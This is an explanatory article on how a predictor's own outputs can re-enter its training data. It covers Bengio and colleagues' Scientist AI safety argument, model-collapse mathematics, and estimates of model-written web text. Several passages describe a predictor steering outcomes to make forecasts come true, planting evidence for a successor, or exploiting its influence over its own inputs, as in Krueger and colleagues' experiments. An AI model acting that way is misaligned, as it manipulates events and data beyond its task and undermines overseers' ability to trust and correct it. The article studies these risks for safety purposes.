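# Keeping training targets clean of a model's own outputs

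## The target a predictor is trained to match, and how its own outputs can enter it

In machine learning, a predictor is a program that takes a question and returns a probability. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to lower a loss, which measures how far its answers are from a target. For most language models, the target is the next word in a large collection of text and, later in training, the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Some safety researchers propose a more exact target, the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follows from a stated starting assumption (the prior) and a stated dataset. The posterior depends on nothing else, so training towards it could not reward the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

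Keeping a predictor's training target clean of its own outputs depends on where the dataset comes from. People publish, quote and act on a predictor's answers, and the resulting web pages, articles and statistics can end up in the data that developers collect for the next version. The predictor's outputs then influence the target that the next version is trained to match.

### Scores with a single best answer

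A scoring rule gives a penalty S(x, Q) to a forecaster who announced the probabilities Q and then saw the outcome x. If outcomes really follow a distribution P, the expected penalty is the average of S(x, Q) over P. In the definition that *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives, the rule is proper if announcing Q = P makes the expected penalty as low as it can be, and strictly proper if every other announcement costs more. The usual example is log loss, which takes one line:

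S(x, Q) = −log q(x)

where q(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70 per cent. Announcing 70 per cent costs 0.61 on average (with natural logarithms), announcing 50 costs 0.69, and announcing 90 costs 0.76. Neither hedging nor exaggeration pays. Log loss also equals minus the log-likelihood, as *Objective Bayesian inference with proper scoring rules* (2017) notes, which is why it serves equally well for fitting a model to data. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend strictly proper scores for both jobs.

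Some proper scores are not strict. Zero–one loss depends only on whether the forecast fell on the correct side of 50 per cent, and, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, a score of this sort does not distinguish between two forecasts on the same side. If the chance of rain is 70 per cent, forecasts of 51 and 99 per cent receive the same score. This matters for safety because when several answers score equally well, something other than the data determines which one the predictor gives.

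A strictly proper score determines which prediction is best for a given source of outcomes, but not what the source is. Log loss trains a predictor to match its own text just as strongly as anyone else's.

### The posterior as a target

Let P₀ be the prior and Dₙ a dataset of n records. The posterior, Pₙ = P₀( · | Dₙ), is the prior conditioned on the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a weighting of theories, where each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the observed data. The paper's prior favours short theories, halving a theory's starting weight for every extra bit of description. The answer to a question is the average of the theories' answers, weighted by their posterior weights.

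If two theories start out equally likely, and the observed data have a probability of 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second, their weights after the data are 0.8 and 0.2. If the chance of a drought is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.4 under the second, the posterior probability of a drought is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Anyone with the same prior and the same data gets this answer. Adding records that the second theory explains better lowers it.

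Real problems involve far too many theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior Pₙ. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires a training objective J with J(Pₙ) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q. A posterior-matching target is a posterior, with its prior and dataset fixed, that J is built to have as its only minimiser. J works much like a strictly proper score, except that Pₙ takes the place of the true distribution. The target is precisely defined, but if the data are thin or misleading, Pₙ is mistaken and a perfectly trained network reproduces the mistake.

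The correct answer is unique except when the condition in the question has probability zero. A conditional probability is a ratio, and in that case the ratio is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a loophole through which a hidden process could influence events, and they would use a separate check to reject such questions.

The design also splits the work between a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which answers questions and can learn largely from synthetic examples that the world model produces. In the ideal case, training on these examples doesn't change the target. They determine which points the network practices on, but the prior and the real data still determine the correct answer at each point. A model's own output, meaning text or data generated by the model being trained or by an earlier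 version of it, changes the target when it is added to Dₙ and treated as evidence.

### Scientist AI and its training rules

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors named this design Scientist AI in February 2025. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced the formal safety argument in July 2026. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe work on the system as still under way, with tests of each component at growing scale.

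A predictor can become accurate by changing the thing it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who can forecast the result correctly by predicting a loss and then throwing the game. If developers scored a predictor on how its forecasts turned out after release, training would favour this behaviour. To avoid that, the 2025 proposal trains the network using only a static dataset and a prior chosen in advance, so the results of its answers never enter training.

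In 2026 Bengio and colleagues made this an explicit rule. The objective, the method for updating the network and the method for choosing among saved versions must not contain any signal that favours or disfavours a predictor because of what deploying its answers does, or would do, in the world. This rules out some ordinary engineering practices, such as releasing five saved versions and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors in use.

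The predictor may still estimate what would follow if someone released a certain answer, including one of its own. It treats the release as an intervention, an action set from outside. A separate layer of auditable code, the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer and may withhold it because of predicted harm.

The rule's mathematical counterpart is consequence-invariance, which means that training does not select a predictor for the real-world effects of deploying its answers. Formally, let σ be any one-to-one rearrangement of the possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability. For example, σ could swap heads and tails in tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, provided nothing else depends on the toss. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ and every question. In other words, its answers don't depend on which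 of two equally likely futures has which label.

The posterior has this property, and the proof is short:

1. By definition, Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).
2. The dataset lies wholly in the past, and σ leaves the past alone, so σDₙ can replace Dₙ.
3. The top and bottom of the fraction are now prior probabilities of rearranged events. Since σ preserves prior probabilities, it drops out of both.
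4. What remains is P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ), which is Pₙ(y | x).

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where the deployed forecast affects the odds of each step. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to behave the same way with left and right swapped, and the swapped behaviour steers the marker towards −5. It could still steer the marker towards zero, which stays in place when left and right are swapped. They acknowledge this limit, and that the protection is only as strong as the symmetries in the prior. They proved the property for the posterior, the end point of training. A half-trained network will almost certainly lack it, so they require the training process as a whole to treat rearranged futures alike, and they concede that this is hard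 to test from outside.

### The single-run guarantee and its limit

Step 2 of the proof is the claim that the dataset lies wholly in the past. The 2026 argument secures this by allowing only certain causal models (sets of equations that specify which variables produce which). In these models, the deployed answers of the predictor trained on Dₙ are not causal ancestors of any record in Dₙ, so they cannot have helped produce the data the predictor learned from.

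The assumption that a predictor's outputs don't affect its training data holds for a single run if developers close the dataset before they release the predictor. It would fail if a web crawler kept adding pages while an early version was answering the public's questions. No model available to the posterior would then correctly describe how those pages were produced, so the models would have to explain echoes of the predictor in some other way, perhaps as agreement among independent writers.

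However, the restriction covers only the predictor trained on n records and those same n records, so it places no limit on record n + 1. Bengio and colleagues say that once someone has observed the consequences of deployment, those observations may go into a larger dataset for a later run. The plan includes some growth of this kind, as the research cycle in the 2025 proposal runs from data to theories to experiments and back to new data. The 2026 paper even suggests staging small cases in which a prediction changes its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data, so that the network learns the effects of releasing an answer.

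A first training run uses the dataset Dₙ and approaches Pₙ. People read the predictor's released answers, and some of what they then write and do becomes records n + 1 to m. A second run trains on the larger dataset Dₘ and approaches Pₘ. The proof of consequence-invariance holds for both runs, because each has a fixed dataset and an objective with a single minimiser, and the first predictor's answers had already been released when the second run began. Yet Pₘ would have been different if the first predictor had released other answers, or none. The guarantee covers what a run selects for once it has its dataset, but not how that dataset was produced.

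Bengio and colleagues reply that the current run gives no reward for steering future data. Its loss depends on Dₙ alone, so a predictor disposed to plant evidence for its successor scores no better than one that is not. This argument is correct but limited. It rules out the most alarming version of the problem, in which training itself teaches a model to shape its future training data. They add that later material enters as attributed observations, which record that a source made a claim but leave open whether the claim is true.

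The safety case also assumes that the target is constructed neutrally, meaning that the prior and dataset serve purely as evidence and background belief. It does not cover data that someone has chosen so that the posterior will steer events. According to the paper, such data would be hard to assemble and very unlikely to arise by accident.

That last judgement is about data arranged to produce a particular effect, but outputs can also accumulate in the data without anyone arranging it. A wrong answer that many people repeat will appear in the next dataset more often than one that everyone ignores, and a carelessly built pipeline counts each repetition as new evidence. Over a series of runs, the predictor habits that leave the most traces in public text would be the most likely to last, even though no loss rewarded them. The safety theorem bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor within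 one run on one dataset, but does not limit drift from run to run.

A model's outputs can also enter its training target through the scaffold. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, and there may be several different values that would each come true if released. For example, a bank may fail if a trusted forecaster predicts that it will, but survive if the forecaster calls it sound. The 2026 design lets the scaffold select among such values at deployment, using explicit criteria about their consequences, such as the lowest predicted harm. Later datasets record the resulting events. Some of the data in the next training run therefore come from a process that selected for consequences, even though the run's own training signal does not.

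An ideal reasoner with complete records could handle much of this. The restriction on the second run allows models in which the *first* predictor's answers caused later text, so Pₘ could in principle trace an echo to its source and discount it. This works only if the records identify the source, which an unlabelled web page does not. The argument for accuracy requires the data to become steadily more informative about how the world works as n grows. Echoes also weaken that argument, because a thousand restatements of one forecast add a thousand to n but very little information about the world.

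### Three meanings of "clean"

A developer who calls a dataset clean may mean that it contains none of the model's own outputs. The developer may also mean that it contains no model-written text, which is text from any language model. Or the developer may mean that it is free of downstream influence, which is any effect of a model's deployed outputs on later data, including effects on what people write themselves.

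Suppose a predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that the price of rice will rise by April, and a public website publishes the forecast with the predictor's short explanation. A journalist quotes a sentence of the explanation in an article. Readers believe it. One posts on a forum, in her own words, that rice is about to get expensive, and many others buy an extra sack. Shops run low, the price goes up, and the national statistics office records the increase. Some months before the forecast, another company's chatbot had written a page of rice recipes. In May the developers collect web data for the next version of their predictor, and the data includes the published forecast and explanation, the article, the forum post, the price record and the recipes.

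| Item in the May collection | Free of the model's own outputs? | Free of all model-written text? | Free of the forecast's downstream influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with the forecast | No | No | No |
| Journalist's article | No, because of the quoted sentence | No, for the same reason | No |
| Reader's forum post | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official price figure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot's recipe page | Yes | No | Yes |

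Deleting the forecast page and the quoted sentence removes the model's own outputs. Deleting the recipe page as well removes all model-written text. The forum post and the price figure remain after both deletions, and inspecting their wording could not reveal what influenced them, since a person wrote the post and a statistics office measured the price. A model's own outputs can also enter a training set without deployment, if developers sample text from the model in the laboratory and add it to the next training set without publishing it.

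A target is independent of the predictor's earlier answers only if its data are free of their influence, and only data from before the first release are sure to qualify. Using only those data would be a serious loss, because some of the influenced data are true and useful. Rice did cost more in April, and a predictor that never learned this would be wrong about rice. The price figure is good evidence, and it is better still if the dataset also records that a widely read forecast came first. The forum post is more of a problem because it repeats the forecast. If enough such posts were counted as independent opinions, the next version would become more confident for no good reason.

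Developers can use five safeguards: tracking the provenance of each document, filtering by watermark or detector, training on snapshots frozen before 2023, measuring against held-out human reference sets, and admitting synthetic data only after verifying it.

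## What self-generated data does to the optimum of training

How much a safeguard has to remove depends on how a model's outputs affect training if they stay in the data. The main quantity is the synthetic share, λ, the fraction of a training set that language models wrote. In a self-consuming loop, each generation of a model learns partly from data that earlier generations produced. The simplest loop assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, so any error comes from the make-up of the data.

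### Mixing real and generated data

Let P be the distribution of the real data and Q(t) the distribution that generation t of the model has learned. If developers sample the model exactly as trained and mix its outputs with real data, the next training set follows (1−λ)P + λQ(t). Log loss is strictly proper, so its only minimiser is the distribution that produced the data. Perfect training therefore gives

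Q(t+1) = (1−λ)P + λQ(t)

Subtracting P from both sides gives Q(t+1) − P = λ(Q(t) − P), so each generation multiplies the error by λ. For any λ below 1, the error shrinks and P is the only fixed point, meaning the only distribution that reproduces itself.

Suppose the true rate of some event is 0.7 and the first model estimates it at 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the next three generations give 0.6, 0.65 and 0.675. With λ = 0.9, the next two give 0.52 and 0.538, and the error takes 22 generations to fall to a tenth of its original size.

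Real networks can't represent every distribution. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, showed that with unlimited samples the best model a network can represent is still a fixed point. They also proved that the loop returns to this point after a small disturbance if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. Their proof covered synthetic shares up to one third. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, extended the stability result to larger synthetic shares, provided the best available model is close enough to the real distribution. If that model matches the real distribution exactly, the convergence rate in their theorem agrees with the factor λ above.

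When λ = 1, the recursion becomes Q(t+1) = Q(t), and P no longer appears in it. The loss in each generation still has a single minimiser, but that minimiser is the previous model. A model that puts the rate at 0.2 therefore reproduces itself just as well as one that puts it at 0.7.

A Bayesian posterior that treats every record as an independent observation of the world also approaches the mixture instead of P as records accumulate, as long as the prior gives the mixture some weight. The training objective still has a single minimiser, as the safety argument requires, but that minimiser now differs from P by λ times the previous model's error, so an accurate previous model does little harm in this idealised loop.

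### Sampling at reduced temperature

Developers often sample a model at a reduced temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) describes a training loop that includes this step. A temperature function converts the learned probabilities into the ones used for sampling, and each generated output is added to the training data.

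At a temperature of one half, the sampler squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a yes-or-no question to which the model gives probability q, the sampled rate of "yes" is

g(q) = q² / (q² + (1−q)²)

If the true rate is 0.7, the next generation learns 0.7(1−λ) + λg(q). Suppose, as an illustration, that λ = 0.5 and the first model is exactly right. Its outputs say "yes" at a rate of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845, so the next model learns 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.845 = 0.772. With λ = 0.8 and a first model at 0.4, the sampled rate is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.308, and the next model learns 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.308 = 0.386. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

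| Generation | λ = 0.5, starting at 0.7 | λ = 0.8, starting at 0.5 | λ = 0.8, starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.772 | 0.540 | 0.386 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.604 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.699 | 0.341 |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.901 | 0.273 |
| Resting point | 0.830 | 0.936 | 0.174 |

The resting points are the values of q that the next generation leaves unchanged. For λ = 0.5 they solve 2q³ − 3.2q² + 1.7q − 0.35 = 0, which has one real solution, near 0.83. For λ = 0.8 the equation is 2q³ − 3.08q² + 1.28q − 0.14 = 0, with solutions near 0.17, 0.43 and 0.94. The middle solution is unstable, so a loop that starts above it climbs to 0.94 and one that starts below it falls to 0.17.

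At λ = 0.8, whether the loop ends up far too high or far too low depends on the starting model, even though the real data showed a rate of 70 per cent throughout and every generation minimised its log loss perfectly. This happens because squaring can as much as double the difference between two models, while mixing multiplies that difference by λ. If λ is no more than one half, the difference always shrinks, so every starting model leads to the same final rate.

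Lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore makes the starting model irrelevant in the long run, but the loop still settles at 0.83 instead of 0.7. At λ = 0.1 it settles near 0.716. In this example, a safeguard that removes most generated text would leave a small error that no amount of further data would correct.

### Counting a model's outputs as evidence

Generated data can also make a model overconfident in a probability without changing the probability itself. For example, a Beta(a, b) distribution, with mean a/(a+b), can describe beliefs about a coin's unknown rate of heads. The uniform prior, under which every rate is equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). Each head adds one to a, and each tail adds one to b. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior is Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.131.

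Now suppose developers freeze a model that has learned this posterior, generate 90 flips at its predicted rate of 2/3, and add them to the dataset as if they were real. If 60 are heads, as expected, the posterior becomes Beta(68, 34). The mean is still 2/3, but the standard deviation falls to 0.046. The probability that the coin favours tails drops from about 11 per cent to about 1 in 3,000, even though the generated flips contain no new information about the coin.

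The mistake lies in how the calculation treats the generated flips. Let θ be the coin's true rate, D the ten real flips and y the generated ones. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | D, y) = P(θ | D) × P(y | θ, D) / P(y | D)

The model produced y from D and some random numbers, without observing the coin again. Given D, the probability of y doesn't depend on the true rate θ, so P(y | θ, D) equals P(y | D). The two terms cancel and leave P(θ | D). The correct posterior is still Beta(8, 4), however many flips the model generates.

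*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) compares generated data to bootstrapping, a statistical technique that draws new samples from an existing dataset. Bootstrapping is useful for estimating uncertainty, but it can't create information that the original data lacked.

The attributed records that Bengio and colleagues propose would prevent the double counting, provided the flips were labeled correctly. Under their scheme, only direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements count as facts about the world, so the dataset would record only that the model reported 60 heads, and the posterior would not change.

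If the label is missing, a Bayesian reasoner has to infer where the flips came from. Suppose it initially considers the coin and the model equally likely sources. Sixty heads is what the model would produce on average, whereas a coin with an uncertain rate could easily have given 50 or 70, so the probability that the model was the source rises to about three quarters. The standard deviation is about 0.12. The reasoner discounts most of the false evidence, but only because it considered that a machine might be the source.

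### Finite samples and the random walk

The model would rarely generate exactly 60 heads. The count would typically be off by four or five, and the next model would learn that error as if it were a property of the coin. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe the result as a random walk of the model's estimated parameters.

In a simple example, a model estimates one average. Generation t has the estimate θ(t) and produces n numbers scattered around it with a variance of 1. The next generation averages those numbers, so its estimate differs from θ(t) by a random error with a variance of 1/n. Each later generation starts from the previous estimate and adds another independent error of the same variance. The variances add up, so after T generations the estimate has a variance of T/n. With n = 100, the typical error is 0.1 after one generation and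 1 after a hundred.

Errors in estimates of spread multiply across generations instead of adding. Xu and colleagues simulated a normal distribution with a known mean and a true variance of 1, estimating the variance in each generation from 100 samples of the one before. Of 10,000 runs, about 10 per cent had an estimate below 0.05 after 100 generations, and over 70 per cent did after 500. By then, the largest estimate exceeded 10,000. Almost every run eventually produces near-identical outputs, even though a few extreme runs make the average squared error grow without limit.

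This is a simple form of model collapse, the loss of accuracy and rare content that researchers have also produced in language and image models. Rare content can disappear because a finite sample may miss it. A phrase that occurs in one sentence out of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. Once the phrase is absent, it never returns if the model learns the sample's frequencies exactly and the loop contains no real data.

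Larger generated samples shorten the steps of the walk. For an unbiased average, Xu and colleagues show that the walk stays close to the truth if the sample size grows slightly faster than the generation number t, for example as t^1.1. In an example where every estimate also errs in the same direction, by about as much as its random error, the sample size has to grow faster than t². Sampling at reduced temperature is a harder case because it shifts every generation in the same direction by an amount that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

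### Weighting real data

Fresh real data pulls the walk back towards the truth. In the set-up that He and colleagues analyse, each generation receives n new real samples and m synthetic ones from the previous model. It averages each group, then combines the two averages with weight w on the real one. Any inherited error is multiplied by 1−w on its way into the new estimate. If each sample has a variance of 1, the variance of the estimate follows

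V(t+1) = w²/n + (1−w)²(V(t) + 1/m)

For any fixed w above zero, it settles at

V = [w² + (1−w)²k] / [n(2w − w²)], where k = n/m

The best constant weight is w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, which gives a variance of w*/n. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, w* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Pooling the data without labeling which samples are real gives the real samples a weight of n/(n+m), which never equals w*. The table applies the formulas to three cases, with variances in multiples of 1/n.

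| Synthetic samples per real sample | Variance using only the new real data | Variance after pooling | Best weight on real data | Variance at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Synthetic data helps here because the developers no longer have the earlier batches of real data. He and colleagues give the example of California's consumer privacy law, under which users can ask a company to keep their information only for a limited time. A model's outputs add no evidence to the data behind them, but once that data is gone they are the only remaining trace of it, and a larger sample preserves that trace with less noise. Keeping the old batches would be better still, because the variance would keep falling with every generation instead of levelling off.

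When a model has to estimate spread as well as an average, too little weight on real data makes the expected error in the spread grow without limit. With 100 synthetic samples per generation, this happens when the weight is below about 1 per cent.

Developers can apply these weights only if they know which samples are real. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study the case where they don't. All the data, old and new, goes into one unlabelled pool, and a share λ of each new batch comes from the current model. The estimates still converge on the truth for any fixed λ below 1, and even when the real share of each batch shrinks to zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

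How fast the error shrinks depends on λ. If λ is below one half, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with purely real data. Above one half, it falls only as N^(−2(1−λ)), because old mistakes stay in the pool and most new records repeat them. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data at λ = 0.9, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1 the error never vanishes, although it stays within twice the error of the original real sample.

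These rates help show when identifying generated text is worthwhile. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations, perfect detection at λ = 0.9 and a million samples increased the effective sample size about a thousandfold. If λ is below one half, the benefit stays bounded however large the pool becomes. But these results depend on faithful sampling from a simple bell curve. In the temperature example, the loop converged to the wrong answer even though half of every batch was real.

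A developer who removes only its own model's outputs may still train on those of other companies. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A stable source is one that never changes, such as natural data or a model that nobody retrains. Errors stay under control if every model has a direct or indirect route from a stable source. But access to a stable source doesn't protect a model that also learns from one with no such route. In one of the paper's examples, a model that trains only on its own outputs collapses, and so does a neighbour that trains on both that model's outputs and a stable source.

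### Whether the loop favours outputs for their effects

People copy some outputs on the web more than others, so those outputs are more likely to enter the next dataset. Suppose answers A and B are equally common in real data, but people copy A twice as often whenever a model gives it. If the model gives A with probability q, then A makes up 2q/(1+q) of the model-written text. If all the training data is model-written (λ = 1), the odds of A double in each generation and pass 1,000 to 1 after ten. If half of it is (λ = 0.5), q settles at about 0.64, the solution to q = 0.25 + q/(1+q). The model comes to favor A in both cases, even though the training loss doesn't reward outputs for being copied.

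Ferbach and colleagues prove a general result about retraining a model on the outputs that people choose. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, users pick one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In their analysis, a user compares K outputs and tends to choose those with a higher reward r(x), which measures how much the user likes output x. When K is very large, retraining on the chosen outputs multiplies the probability of each output by e to the power r(x), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

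Repeating this t times gives the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model explicitly for people's approval. The equivalent training has a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. If the loop uses only chosen outputs, it converges on those with the highest reward. Adding real data keeps the loop within a bounded distance of the real distribution, but that distribution is no longer a fixed point unless all outputs have the same reward. A filter that is more likely to keep some documents than others can distort the data in a similar way.

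People's choices in these loops favour texts and pictures for their effects, which is different from giving a model the goal of being copied. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether training can teach a program to exploit its own influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender system, for example, could become more accurate by learning its users' tastes, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

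"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would acquire the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive can therefore be present but stay hidden until someone changes the training method.

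In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable at the next step and easier to predict. Ordinary training, which adjusts the program after each error, almost never led the program to exploit this. Population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often did. This failure was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement, even though the loss function was the same.

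Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing among saved predictors by their results in use, and the population step does this on a small scale. The experiment supports their rule. It also suggests that developers could undo the protection between runs, for instance by basing each new predictor on the earlier one with the best results in use.

Besides selection among learners, the learning algorithm itself could be a cause. Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program gains now by defecting but leaves itself worse off at the next step. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, settled into cooperation in three of five runs, even though the experimenters had set it to value only the immediate reward. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so cooperating appeared to increase the immediate reward. This effect requires the learner to collect data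 as it acts, so it can't occur in training on a fixed dataset.

The experiments show that a training method can favour behaviour that exploits its own effects even when the loss alone does not. They are not evidence of hidden plans or intentions. In the prisoner's dilemma test with population-based training, a single adjustable number determined how the program played. The experimenters built the opportunity for influence into every environment. Neither Krueger and colleagues nor Ferbach and colleagues tested whether a large language model retrained on its most widely copied texts would develop a general tendency to write text that gets copied.

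Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner inherits the results of its actions. It brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in most of the small tests, but did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced larger and faster changes in users' interests.

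## How much model-written text reaches training sets, and what it has done

In the simple loops described so far, a training set that is half model-written gives very different results from one that is almost entirely model-written. Developers seldom publish the synthetic share λ of their training sets, and for web text they usually don't know it. Researchers estimate it by examining the text's sources.

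### Routes of entry

The web is the largest source of training text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies billions of public pages about once a month, and developers filter these copies into corpora such as FineWeb. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested whether machine-made nonsense gets through, using pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated text. Two crawls had captured 36 of these pages. One page survived among the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb took from those crawls, although it contained phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". That is a low rate, but filters of this kind look for text that reads badly, so they are less likely to catch chatbot prose, which is usually fluent.

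Model-written code enters training sets through public repositories such as GitHub. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues, based on the work of 170,000 developers, that AI wrote 29 to 30 per cent of the Python functions from US contributors at the end of 2024. Their paper, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), has to assume that private company code resembles public code to extend its results to the whole economy.

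More recent counts rely on traces that coding agents leave. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched over 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits (saved changes) by Anthropic's agent Claude Code in data up to late 2025. Only 3.3 per cent came from the agent's own account. The rest appeared under other names, with a signature in the commit message, so a developer who excluded only the agent's account would keep nearly all of these commits. The count misses agents that leave no trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied a panel of about 1,000 projects and found traceable AI use in 10.3 per cent of proposed changes in the first quarter of 2026 and 16.8 per cent in the second.

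Estimates of the AI-generated share of text on reference and discussion sites vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an analysis suggesting that AI may have generated over 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles. It also cites figures of roughly 40 per cent for news contributions on Medium and Quora, and 2.5 per cent for Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. Wikipedia also contains older text generated by conventional bots, which wrote more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025). These articles aren't model-written, but a developer who treats all of Wikipedia as human writing would mislabel them.

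People paid to write or label data for researchers also use chatbots. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed chatbot-written answers. The rate was 60 per cent among those with over five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Twenty-five of the 44 discarded the suspect answers, and six kept them without special treatment. Earlier studies it cites estimated chatbot use among such workers at 30 to 40 per cent in 2023 and 34 per cent in 2025.

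Developers also train on their users' conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six chatbot developers and found that all six use both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Anthropic required users to opt in until September 2025, when it switched to an opt-out. These conversations are certain to contain the developer's own outputs, but they are also the easiest source to label, because the developer records whether the user or the chatbot sent each message. Users' messages are harder to label, since people paste in model-written text and repeat what a chatbot has told them.

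The last route is the deliberate generation of training text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Arcee AI's language model Trinity Large. About 6.5 trillion of them came from rewriting web pages. The model's training mix held 20 trillion tokens, so if it included all the generated text, this route alone made λ about 0.4.

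### How much of the web is model-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, give the most careful estimate for web pages. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026 and ran them through detectors, programs that classify text as human-written or model-written. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year afterwards.

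Detectors make two kinds of error, and both affect the estimate. If a detector catches a fraction s of model-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction e of human ones, and the true share is p, it flags a share f = sp + e(1−p). Solving for p gives

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

For example, if s is 0.72, e is 0.045 and the detector flags 25 per cent of pages, the true share is about 30 per cent. Visokay and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. On pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. On benchmark texts, it flagged 72 per cent of fully model-written English but only 36 per cent of model-written text in other languages.

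| Pages in the August 2026 snapshot | Estimated share containing model-written or model-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central | 27.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for the overall figure is 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, which probably overstates its certainty. The result depends heavily on s. Visokay and colleagues calculate that including a benchmark too similar to the detector's own training data would have lowered their estimate by roughly a fifth. Their non-English figures depend on test texts from 2023-era models in only some of the languages.

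The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reports a much lower share. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same main detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, and it flagged 10 per cent. They did not correct for the detector's errors. The formula raises their figure only to about 13 per cent, assuming the 72 per cent catch rate above and a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, which is roughly what they saw on pages from before ChatGPT.

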